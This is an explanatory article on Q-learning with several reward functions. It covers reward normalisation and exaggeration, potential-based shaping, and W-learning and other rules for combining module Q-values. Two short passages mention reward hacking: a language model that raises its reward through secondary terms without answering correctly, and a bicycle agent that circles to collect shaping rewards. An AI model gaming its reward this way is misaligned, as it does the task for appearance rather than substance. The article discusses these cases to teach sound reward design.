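# Normalising and exaggerating rewards when a Q-learning agent has several reward functions

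## Q-learning with several reward functions: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards instead of examples of correct behaviour. A reward function gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest total. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods.

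Standard Q-learning has a single reward function. Many tasks have several goals, and a designer may find it easier to write one reward function for each, such as one for picking up dirt and another for keeping a battery charged. The agent can still take only one action at a time, so when the goals call for different actions, the goal it favours depends largely on the sizes of the rewards. An agent that gets 10 for dirt and 1 for charging behaves differently from one that gets 1 for dirt and 10 for charging, although multiplying either reward function by a positive constant would not change the behaviour an agent learns from that function alone.

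Mark Humphrys worked on this problem at Cambridge between 1995 and 1997. Humphrys (1995), *W-learning*, started from Rodney Brooks's layered robots. Each layer was a complete path from sensing to acting, and the programmer decided which layer could override which. Humphrys replaced the layers with Q-learners that competed as equals, each with its own reward function, and looked for ways to settle the competition without a programmer. A conference paper, Humphrys (1996), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight methods. The doctoral thesis of the same title, Humphrys (1997), added a fuller theory and tested the methods mainly on a simulated house robot.

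Most earlier work with several learners in one agent dealt with subtasks that run to completion one after another. Humphrys was interested in goals that run in parallel and interrupt each other, as when an animal has to feed and watch for predators. Such goals may never be finished, only partly satisfied. The thesis calls each competing learner an "agent", but "module" is clearer because "agent" can then refer to the whole system.

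### Q-values and the update rule

At each time step, the agent observes a state x, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state y. The theory assumes that the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

A good policy has to look beyond the next reward. Q-learning therefore works with a discounted total, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

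r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(x, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts optimally from then on. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that an agent that knows these values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It doesn't need a model of its environment or a prediction of where its actions lead.

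The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(y, b)]

Here max Q(y, b) is the agent's highest current Q-value for any action b in the new state y. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of y. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate.

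Suppose the old value is 2, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the new state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The new value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.75.

Repeated updates pass the value of a distant reward back to the actions that lead to it. Humphrys explains this with Watkins's example of an animal that finds a waterhole. If drinking is worth 10 and nothing else brings a reward, the Q-value of drinking reaches 10 first. On later visits, the Q-value of the step that leads to the waterhole rises towards 9, and that of the step before it towards 8.1. The agent learns a chain of sensible actions without ever storing the chain itself.

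Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-values converge to the correct ones under certain conditions. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must keep a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, and it must try every pair infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must also shrink over time, with an infinite sum so that learning doesn't stall before reaching the correct value, and a finite sum of squares so that random variation dies away. Humphrys used the rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which make each Q-value the average of all the fresh estimates so far. The proof does not cover neural networks, which designers use when the table would be too large.

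Q-values can be much larger than the rewards they are computed from. With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step gives a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Two reward functions with the same maximum reward can therefore produce Q-values of very different sizes, because one gives rewards more often or uses a higher discount factor.

### Adding the rewards or combining the Q-values

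An agent with several reward functions receives several rewards at each step and has to combine them, or the Q-values learned from them, to choose an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between combining the rewards before learning and combining the Q-values when the agent acts.

Combining the rewards usually means taking a weighted sum, such as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and learning one Q-function (the full set of Q-values) from the result. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) formally defines the weights as non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and express the relative importance of the goals. The weights express relative importance only if the rewards are in comparable units. If one reward runs up to 100 and another runs up to 1, equal weights leave the smaller one with almost no influence.

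The weighted sum is also the usual choice outside Q-learning. Most reinforcement learning for robots merges several reward terms into one number, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025). For training language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that starts from the correctness of the answer, adds a term for grounding and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. Such a sum is easy to tune, but because each term counts independently, a model can raise its reward through the secondary terms without giving a correct answer.

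The alternative is to give each reward function its own module, with its own Q-function, and to combine the Q-values in every state. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the simplest combination rule, in which the agent adds up the modules' Q-values for each possible action and takes the action with the highest sum. Here is one state of a cleaning robot, with invented numbers.

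| | Go to the dirt | Go to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt module | 4 | 3 |
| Charging module | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 6 |

The robot goes to the charger. When the modules' Q-values are summed, the choice depends on each module's action gap, the difference between its Q-values for the two actions. The charging module's gap of 2 in favour of the charger is larger than the dirt module's gap of 1 in favour of the dirt.

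Separate modules can have a much easier learning problem. A module whose reward depends only on reaching the charger needs only the charger's location, and can ignore the dirt, the walls and everything else in the state. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen et al., 2017) splits up the reward function of even a single task for a similar reason, since several simple Q-functions may be easier to learn than one complicated one.

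### How every module learns from the same step

A module can learn even when the agent takes an action that the module did not recommend. This is because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Its update rule uses the highest Q-value in the new state, whether or not the agent then takes the corresponding action. It needs only the record of one step: state, action, reward and new state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such records can come from any source, including older versions of the policy and the logs of a different system. The records need not be consecutive.

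Humphrys uses this property to train all the modules together. After the agent takes an action, each module receives a reward from its own reward function and updates its own Q-value for that action, regardless of which module chose it. In the step worked out above, the dirt module received a reward of 1 and its Q-value rose from 2 to 3.75. Suppose the charging module had a Q-value of 4 for the same action, received a reward of 0 and had a best Q-value of 3 in the new state. Its new estimate would be 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and with α = 0.5 its Q-value would fall from 4 to 3.35.

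The modules must share the same set of actions, and each needs enough experience of every action in every state it distinguishes. If one module always wins, the others get little evidence about the actions it never takes. Humphrys dealt with this by picking the winning module at random during learning.

Learning in this way can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Each module's Q-values are calculated as if that module will choose every later action, which may not happen in an agent with several modules. Suppose that one action leads to a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 for dirt and the right branch gives 10 for charging, and the agent can take only one of them. Another action immediately gives a reward of 6 for each goal. No further rewards follow in either case. With γ = 0.9, each module values the fork at 9 and the immediate reward at 6. The sums are 18 and 12, so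 the agent heads for the fork, where it can collect a reward worth only 9. An agent that had learned one Q-function from the summed rewards would value the fork at 9 and the immediate rewards at 12, and would correctly choose the immediate rewards.

Russell and Zimdars therefore conclude that separate Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour for the agent as a whole. Their remedy is Sarsa, a related method that replaces the highest Q-value in the new state with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes there. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another remedy, in which all modules use the next action with the highest summed Q-value. The sum of their updates then equals a single Q-learner's update on the summed reward.

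Both remedies make rewards harder to adjust. A module's Q-values then depend on what the whole agent will do next, and therefore on the other modules, so changing the size of one reward can make every module's Q-values out of date. Under separate Q-learning, each Q-function depends only on its own reward function and the world, so a designer can learn it once and rescale it afterwards.

### Zero point and unit

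A reward function, like a temperature scale, has a zero point and a unit, and both are conventions. For example, a module might receive a reward of 1.5 when it picks up dirt and 1.1 at every other step. Subtracting 1.1 from both rewards moves the zero point and gives 0.4 and 0. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 changes the unit and gives 15 and 11.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward adds k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ), to every Q-value, which leaves the action gaps unchanged. For example, with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1.1 from every reward lowers every Q-value by 11. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every Q-value, and therefore every action gap, by c.

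Neither change alters which action a module ranks highest, but either can alter what the agent does, depending on the combination rule. In the table above, adding 10 to both of the charging module's Q-values would raise both sums by 10, and the robot would still go to the charger. If the rule is instead to take the action with the single highest Q-value in any module, the robot originally goes to the dirt, because the dirt module's 4 is the highest entry. After the addition, the highest entry is the charging module's 13, and the robot goes to the charger.

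Normalisation gives a reward function, or the values learned from it, a standard zero point or a standard size. Humphrys uses the word only for setting the zero point by subtracting the lowest reward from every reward, so that 1.5 and 1.1 become 0.4 and 0. Normalising the size means dividing by some measure of how large the numbers are, so that rewards of 20 and 0 might become 1 and 0.

Exaggeration means multiplying one reward function by a constant above 1 so that its goal has more influence. With a multiplier of 5, for example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 5 and 0. Humphrys compares this to changing the unit of measurement. In the table, a multiplier of 3 turns the dirt module's Q-values into 12 and 9. The sums become 13 and 12, so the robot goes to the dirt. Any multiplier above 2 would have done this, because it makes the dirt module's gap of 1 larger than the charging module's gap of 2.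 A multiplier between 0 and 1 weakens the goal. Humphrys adds in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, part of an online version of the thesis's appendix, that the constant must be above 0. A multiplier of 0 would erase the module's preferences, and a negative one would reverse them.

A designer who wants to both normalise and exaggerate rewards has to normalise them first. Exaggerating rewards of 1 and 0 to 5 and 0 and then dividing by the largest reward gives 1 and 0 again.

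## Checking what can be changed in one reward function without changing its policy

A designer who rescales one module's rewards usually wants to change that module's influence over the agent without changing its preferences. In two appendices to the thesis, Humphrys works out which changes to a reward function do this. The answer depends on how many different reward values the function contains, and on the unstated assumption that the task never ends.

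### Reward functions with two values

Consider a module that receives a reward r whenever some good event happens and a smaller reward s at every other step. Let c be the discounted amount of good events that follow when the agent takes action a in state x. A good event now adds 1 to c, a good event one step later adds γ, and one two steps later adds γ². Let d be the discounted amount of all the other steps. Then

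Q(x, a) = cr + ds

Every step brings either r or s, so c + d = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For another action b, with amounts e and f, Q(x, b) = er + fs, and e + f has the same total. Because the totals are equal, any lead that a has over b in good events is matched by an equal shortfall in other steps, so d − f = −(c − e). Subtracting the second Q-value from the first then gives

Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) = (c − e)(r − s)

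Since r is larger than s, the sign of the difference depends only on whether c is larger than e. The better action is therefore the one followed by the higher discounted count of good events, whatever the sizes of r and s. If outcomes are random, a good event with probability p adds p times its discount to the count, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The optimal policy is the same for every r above s, though showing this takes a little more care than Humphrys gives it. The amounts c and e assume that the agent acts optimally after its first action, so they could change with r and s if the optimal policy did. The discounted total reward of any policy is s/(1 − γ) + c(r − s), where c is now the amount of good events under that policy, so the policy with the largest c is best for every r above s.

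Rewards of (10, 9), meaning 10 for the good event and 9 otherwise, therefore produce the same policy as (10, 0). Suppose that γ is 0.9, that action a brings the good event immediately and action b brings it one step later, and that no more good events follow. With (10, 9), the Q-values of a and b are 91 and 90.9. With (10, 0), they are 10 and 9. Action a has the higher Q-value in both cases, but the action gap is 0.1 with (10, 9) and 1 with (10, 0). The size of r − s affects behaviour only when modules compete.

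The result holds for a fixed discount factor γ. Changing γ changes c and e, and can reverse the ranking of an action that brings one good event soon and an action that brings several later.

### Multiplying or shifting every reward

Some changes, such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant m, preserve the best policy for any number of reward values. If reward rᵢ has probability P(i) at some step, the expected reward at that step changes from the sum of rᵢP(i) to the sum of mrᵢP(i), which is m times as large. Every policy's discounted total and every Q-value are therefore also multiplied by m. Because m is positive, the policy with the highest total stays the same.

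The same is true during learning. If the starting Q-values are zero, or if the designer multiplies them by m as well, each Q-value in the rescaled module is always exactly m times what it would be in the original module after the same experience.

Multiplying the rewards by m may still change how the agent explores. Humphrys sometimes used Boltzmann (softmax) exploration, a common method that picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a "temperature" that the designer lowers over time. With two actions and T = 1, an action gap of 0.1 gives the better action a 52% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance. Multiplying the rewards by m has the same effect as dividing T by m, so a designer who does this should also multiply T by m.

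Subtracting the lowest reward also leaves the policy unchanged. It lowers the reward at every step by the same amount, whatever the agent does, so all the Q-values fall equally.

Humphrys's course notes at Dublin City University combine the two operations. Starting from rewards of (10, 5), subtracting 5 gives (5, 0), multiplying by 2/5 gives (2, 0), and adding 3 gives (5, 3). A designer can use these steps to turn any two-value reward function into any other that keeps the same order. In another example from the notes, the agent learns the same policy whether the rewards for a good thing, a bad thing and anything else are 1 million, −1 million and 0, or 1, −1 and 0.

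### Reward functions with three or more values

With three values, keeping the order is no longer enough. Humphrys shows this with a module that receives r₁ for the best event, r₂ for a good event and r₃ otherwise. Action a leads to r₃ four times, then r₁ once, then r₂ forever. Action b leads to r₂ forever. The two sequences differ only in their first five steps, so

Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) = γ⁴(r₁ − r₂) − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)(r₂ − r₃)

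The first term is what the module gains from the best event, and the second is what it gives up while waiting for that event. With r₂ = 1, r₃ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the two terms are equal when r₁ is about 6.24. The module prefers b when r₁ is below this threshold and a when it is above. Lowering γ to 0.6 raises the threshold to about 17.8.

The table below starts from rewards of (6, 1, 0) with γ = 0.9 and changes them in three ways.

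| Change | Rewards (r₁, r₂, r₃) | Q(x, a) | Q(x, b) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 1, 0) | 9.84 | 10.00 | b |
| All doubled | (12, 2, 0) | 19.68 | 20.00 | b |
| 2 added to all | (8, 3, 2) | 29.84 | 30.00 | b |
| Only r₁ raised | (7, 1, 0) | 10.50 | 10.00 | a |

A module with two reward values maximises only one quantity, the discounted amount of good events. A module with three has to balance the best events against the good ones. Action a brings more of the best event, but action b brings more steps that are at least good, so the sizes of the rewards determine which action the module chooses. If one action brought more of both, the module would choose it for any reward sizes that kept the same order.

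A designer must preserve the relative position of the middle reward between the other two, (r₂ − r₃)/(r₁ − r₃). This ratio is 1/6 in the first three rows of the table and 1/7 in the last. The Dublin City University notes show the same constraint with an attempt to convert one three-value function into another. The designer can choose two of the new values freely, as long as they keep their order, but those two determine the third.

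Changing one reward alone is still useful when the designer wants a different policy. The notes describe an action that brings 100 or −100 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 0. A designer who wants the agent to avoid the loss above all else can change −100 to −1,000, which lowers the expected reward to −450. But raising only the top reward is a poor way to give a module more influence over the others, because it may change the module's policy. The module may even end up choosing the same action as the module it was competing against.

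### Tasks that end

The two-value result relies on c + d being the same for every action. That is true if the rewards continue forever, or if every episode (a run of the task from start to finish) has the same length. It fails if some actions end the episode sooner than others. Let L(a) and L(b) be the discounted numbers of steps that follow the two actions. The difference becomes

Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) = (c − e)(r − s) + s(L(a) − L(b))

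The second term is the value of the extra steps. It vanishes if s is 0, but otherwise it can outweigh the first term.

Suppose the good event ends the episode, the rewards are (2, 1) and γ is 0.9. Finishing is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the module learns never to finish. Subtracting the lowest reward changes the rewards to (1, 0). Finishing is then worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so the module learns to finish at once. With s = 1, the original module would learn to finish only if r were above 10.

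A shift can also make all policies equally good. In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Subtracting the lowest reward, which is 1, leaves 0 at every step, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the pole balanced.

Humphrys had little reason to deal with such cases. He mentions states that an agent can never leave, but mainly because they would stop it from learning about anywhere else, and he argues that no lifelike world would contain them. The simulated worlds in his thesis had none. Many later test tasks do end, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If every step carries a penalty, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, but if adding a constant turns the penalty into a reward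 of 1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. This problem arose in the paper's experiments on learning reward functions from human preferences. Under a common model, people prefer whichever of two short stretches of behaviour has the higher total reward. Adding a constant to every reward does not change these preferences, so the data cannot determine the constant, even though the constant may affect whether the best policy is to finish the task.

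We can understand the failure by imagining that the episode continues after its end, with a reward of 0 at every step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends adding such steps when learning rewards from preferences. With these steps included, the module with rewards of (2, 1) has three reward values, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from only the first two changes the relative positions of the three values, which can change the policy of a three-value module.

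The safe shift also subtracts 1 from the reward at each imaginary step. The state after the end is then worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 and staying is worth 0, so staying is better by 8, as it was before the shift. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't cause this problem, because the rewards of 0 at the imaginary steps stay 0.

The designer has to decide, based on the task, whether the module should finish. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) suggests adjusting the value of the final state when the discounted rewards don't express the intended objective. Lowering this value encourages the agent to keep going if the rewards are positive, and raising it encourages the agent to finish quickly if they are negative.

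### Potential-based shaping

A designer can safely add more than a constant to the rewards. Reward shaping adds rewards to guide learning, for instance for progress towards a distant goal, but careless shaping can change the policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra rewards for progress towards its goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra rewards repeatedly.

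Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from x to y:

F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x)

Suppose the potential is 0 in the hall and 5 in the corridor, which is nearer the charger, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the hall to the corridor earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and the agent gains 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 from the round trip.

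The same cancellation happens on any path. Shaping adds each intermediate state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. After n steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the first state and xₙ the last. If the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in a state by that state's potential and leaves the action gaps unchanged.

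Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, the only changes sure to preserve the optimal policy are additions of this form and multiplication by a positive constant. Other changes may preserve it in a particular task. In the three-value example, raising r₁ from 2 to 6 does not alter the preferred action, but a designer could know this only by working out the values.

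*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) explains that a constant shift in reward is the special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential φ. The extra reward is then γφ − φ = −(1 − γ)φ at every step. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of 10.

This also explains the failure in tasks that end. The term γⁿΦ(xₙ) remains if the episode stops after n steps, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can change the optimal policy. The usual remedy is to give the final state a potential of 0. For the module with rewards of (2, 1), the step that ends the episode then receives an extra reward of 0 − 10 = −10 and every other step receives −1, so the correctly shifted rewards are −8 for finishing and 0 for staying.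 At those reward sizes, the module had reason to avoid finishing, even though the designer called it good.

### Shifts and starting values

Even a shift that preserves the optimal policy can affect how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each of its starting Q-values is higher by the potential of the state. The correction to an old Q-value is proportional to the difference between the new estimate and the old value. For the shaped learner, this difference is

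r + γΦ(y) − Φ(x) + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

The other learner's Q-values already include the potentials, and writing the potentials out gives the same expression. The two learners therefore make identical corrections throughout. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their exploration method depends only on differences between Q-values, as softmax does.

For a learner whose Q-values start at zero, adding k to every reward is thus equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the Q-values at −k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect as starting at 10. If 10 is more than any action is worth, the Q-value of each action the agent tries falls, and the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Optimistic starting values like these therefore make an agent explore. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic tasks with a goal to reach, they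 let the agent find the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. If the values start too low, the time can grow exponentially.

Subtracting the lowest reward can slow down exploration by making an optimistic starting value pessimistic. With rewards of (0, −1) and γ = 0.9, all the true Q-values lie between −10 and 0, so a starting value of 0 is optimistic. Normalising the rewards to (1, 0) moves the true Q-values to between 0 and 10, which makes the same starting value pessimistic. Starting the normalised module at 10 would restore the original course of learning. With a lookup table and enough experience of every action, the starting values don't affect the final Q-values. They also had little chance to matter in Humphrys's smaller experiments, because the agent explored at random.

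Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, whose outputs usually start near zero and are harder to set directly. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, argue that shifting the rewards is a practical substitute for setting those outputs. In their experiments, a shift of −0.5 helped a deep Q-network explore MountainCar and several small navigation tasks. They also examined a popular curiosity method that adds a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar situations. At first everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts like a positive shift and discourages exploration. The deep Q-network did worse with this bonus than without it, and better once they subtracted a constant that kept the bonus negative.

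A positive shift helped when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded steps and could not try anything new, while negative shifts made learning worse. With a positive shift, actions missing from the records keep values that are low compared with the rest, so the agent avoids them. Sun and colleagues offer no theory for choosing the size of the shift. They also assume that a shift of b moves every optimal Q-value by b/(1 − γ), which is not generally true in a task that ends. MountainCar ends when the car reaches the goal, so a negative shift makes finishing early more attractive as well as encouraging exploration. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies the same idea to an agent that adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm, again to avoid setting the network's starting values by hand.

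Large shifts also make learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example in which an agent cycles through three states, earning 3 on one move and 0 on the other two. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner has to get the common part, about 100, nearly right before it can detect the differences of 1 or 2, and small errors in a neural network can hide them. In tasks that never end, standard methods did much worse when Naik and colleagues added a constant to all the rewards, while versions that subtracted the average reward were unaffected.

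In a task that never ends, a designer can avoid these side effects by letting a module finish learning and then shifting or multiplying its Q-values instead of its rewards.

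## Choosing a rule that turns several Q-functions into one action

Once each module has its own Q-function, the agent needs a combination rule that turns the modules' Q-values in the current state into one action. The rule also determines what a designer has to normalise. In the formulas below, Qᵢ(x, a) is module i's Q-value for action a in state x, and aᵢ is the action with the highest Qᵢ(x, a) in that state.

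### Three rules

The simplest rule is to obey the module with the highest single Q-value. The agent takes the action a with the largest value of

maxᵢ Qᵢ(x, a)

Humphrys calls this rule W=Q. In his scheme each module assigns a weight W to its preferred action, and this rule sets W to that action's Q-value. He compares it to judging a society by the welfare of its best-off member.

Another rule is to add up the Q-values, as in the cleaning robot example, and take the action with the largest value of

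Σᵢ Qᵢ(x, a)

Russell and Zimdars call this design Q-decomposition, and other researchers call the rule "greatest mass". The rule can select a compromise that no module ranks first. If a dirt module values three actions at 10, 0 and 8, and a charging module values them at 0, 10 and 8, the sums are 10, 10 and 16, so the agent takes the third action.

W-learning, which Humphrys invented, obeys the module that would lose most if the agent overruled it. When the agent obeys module k, module i's loss is

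Wᵢ(x) = Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, aₖ)

A module's loss can be small because little is at stake, as when no predator is near a module for avoiding predators, or because the winning module's action happens to suit it. Humphrys considered a simpler weight, the gap between the values of a module's best and worst actions, but that gap is the same whatever the other modules recommend. With that weight, a module would compete hard even in states where the winning action already suited it.

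### How W-learning estimates the losses

If all the modules have the same set of actions, the agent can calculate the losses directly from the Q-values. Humphrys also wanted a method for modules with different actions, where module i may have no Q-value for the action that module k selects. W-learning therefore estimates the loss from what happens. After each step, every module except the winner makes this update:

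Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(x) + α [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b))]

Here Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) is the module's estimated return if the agent takes the module's preferred action, aᵢ. The inner bracket is the module's return from the action the agent actually took, calculated as the module's own reward rᵢ for the step plus the discounted value of the new state y. The difference is one sample of the loss, and the update moves the stored W-value part of the way towards it.

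Suppose a module's best Q-value in a state is 5, but another module wins. The losing module receives a reward of 0, and its best Q-value in the next state is 3. With γ = 0.9, the outcome is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the losing module, so its loss is 5 − 2.7 = 2.3. If its old W-value was 1 and α is 0.5, its new W-value is 1.65. The module then has a better chance of winning the next time the agent reaches this state.

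The update resembles the one for Q-learning, but the difference in the bracket settles at the average loss that the current winner causes, instead of shrinking to zero with practice. The winner's own average loss is zero, so if it also made the update, its W-value would sink until another module overtook it, and the leader would keep changing forever. Humphrys therefore does not update the winner's W-value. A challenger can then take the lead only if its loss is larger than the one that put the current winner there. If the losses are exact, the winning W-value rises at each change of leader, so the changes must eventually stop.

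Only the losing modules update their W-values, so a winner's W-value that is too high by accident may never come down. Humphrys starts all W-values at zero or below to prevent this. One unlucky sample can still make the wrong module win permanently, so he also suggests choosing the winner by softmax at first, which makes every module lose sometimes.

W-values also become less accurate when modules receive only part of the state. The robot's fire module's input includes the direction of the smoke but not the location of the dirt. Its single W-value for "smoke in direction 5" therefore averages cases where the dirt module steers the robot towards the smoke with cases where it steers the robot away.

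When the modules have the same set of actions, Humphrys uses a faster version called Negotiated W-learning. At every step, the agent picks a module at random as leader and calculates how much each other module would lose if the leader chose the action. If the largest loss exceeds the leader's W-value, which starts at zero, the module with that loss becomes the leader and the calculation repeats. With n modules, this takes at most n + 1 rounds. Humphrys's house robot had eight modules and needed 2.3 rounds on average.

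### A state and its mirror image

Humphrys compares W=Q with W-learning using a state where two modules disagree.

| State x | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under W=Q, the agent takes action 1 because 1.1 is the highest entry. Module 2 then gets nothing, although action 2 would have given it 0.9 and reduced module 1's value by only 0.1. Under W-learning, module 2 wins because its loss of 0.9 is larger than module 1's loss of 0.1, so the agent takes action 2. Summing the Q-values also selects action 2, with a total of 1.9 against 1.1 for action 1.

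A designer could fix W=Q in this state by multiplying module 2's Q-values by any factor above 1.1/0.9 (about 1.22). But the agent may also meet a state in which the two modules' Q-values are swapped.

| State y | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Module 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Action 2 is again the better compromise, and W=Q again selects action 1. To make W=Q select action 2 here, the designer would have to multiply module 2's Q-values by less than 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The earlier case required a multiplier above 1.22, so no single multiplier works for both.

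Shifting the values as well does not help. If the designer multiplies module 2's Q-values by m and adds k, then 0.9m + k must be above 1.1 in state x, and 1.1m + k must be below 0.9 in state y. These conditions contradict each other for any positive m, because 1.1m is larger than 0.9m. The sum and W-learning, by contrast, lead to action 2 in both states for any multiplier between 1/9 and 9.

Humphrys expected conflicts like this to be typical, since a module that would benefit from a small concession in one state will be able to make one in another. They were uncommon in the house robot, where W=Q had the second-highest score of the methods he tested. Two actions that are almost equally good for one of the robot's modules are usually moves in similar directions, so they tend to be almost equally good for the other modules too. Module 2's value of 0 in state x would then be more like 0.8,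 and the choice of rule would make little difference.

### Where the sum and W-learning disagree

With two modules and two actions, the sum and W-learning always agree, because both choose the action preferred by the module with the larger action gap. With more modules, several small gaps can outweigh a large one in the sum. In one of Humphrys's examples, module 1 values two actions at 10 and 0, and six other modules value them at 3 and 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so the agent takes the second action, which is worth nothing to module 1. W-learning compares the modules' losses individually, so module 1 wins because its loss of 10 is larger than the loss of 2 for each of the others.

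Humphrys favours W-learning here because a gap that large suggests that this is module 1's last chance to get the reward. If module 1 could return to the same state two steps later, its Q-value for the other action would be about 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 instead of 0. He concedes that W-learning can let one module impose equally large losses on several others, but he expects this to be rare because different modules will usually face such large losses in different states.

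With more actions, the result of W-learning can depend on which module leads first. Another of Humphrys's examples has four modules and four actions. The last two rows below give each action's total Q-value and the largest loss it causes any module.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Module 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
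| Module 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.48 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Action 4 has the highest summed Q-value. If W-learning starts with module 4 in the lead, module 3 loses 0.5 and takes over. No other module loses more than 0.3 under action 3, so module 3 keeps the lead and the agent takes action 3. If W-learning starts with module 1 in the lead, module 2 loses 1 and takes over. Module 1 then also loses 1, which is not enough to regain the lead, so the agent takes action 2.

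When the modules share their actions, Humphrys recommends skipping the competition and choosing the action with the smallest value of

maxᵢ [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a)]

This rule gives action 3 in the table. Like the sum, it can select a compromise, whereas W-learning only takes an action that some module ranks first. Humphrys tested neither this rule nor the sum in the house robot.

### What each rule is sensitive to

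W=Q compares Q-values directly, so it depends on each module's zero point. With γ = 0.9, a module whose rewards are (1.5, 1.1) has Q-values between 11 and 15. A competing module whose rewards are (1, 0) has Q-values between 0 and 10, so it can never win. Subtracting 1.1 from the first module's rewards gives (0.4, 0) and Q-values between 0 and 4. The competing module can now win, although the subtraction doesn't change how either module ranks its actions.

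Summing the Q-values and W-learning both depend only on the differences between a module's Q-values for different actions, so they treat (1.5, 1.1) and (0.4, 0) the same way. In a task that never ends, adding k to all of one module's rewards doesn't affect the W-learning update, because the expected value rises by k/(1 − γ) and the actual outcome rises by k + γk/(1 − γ), which is the same amount.

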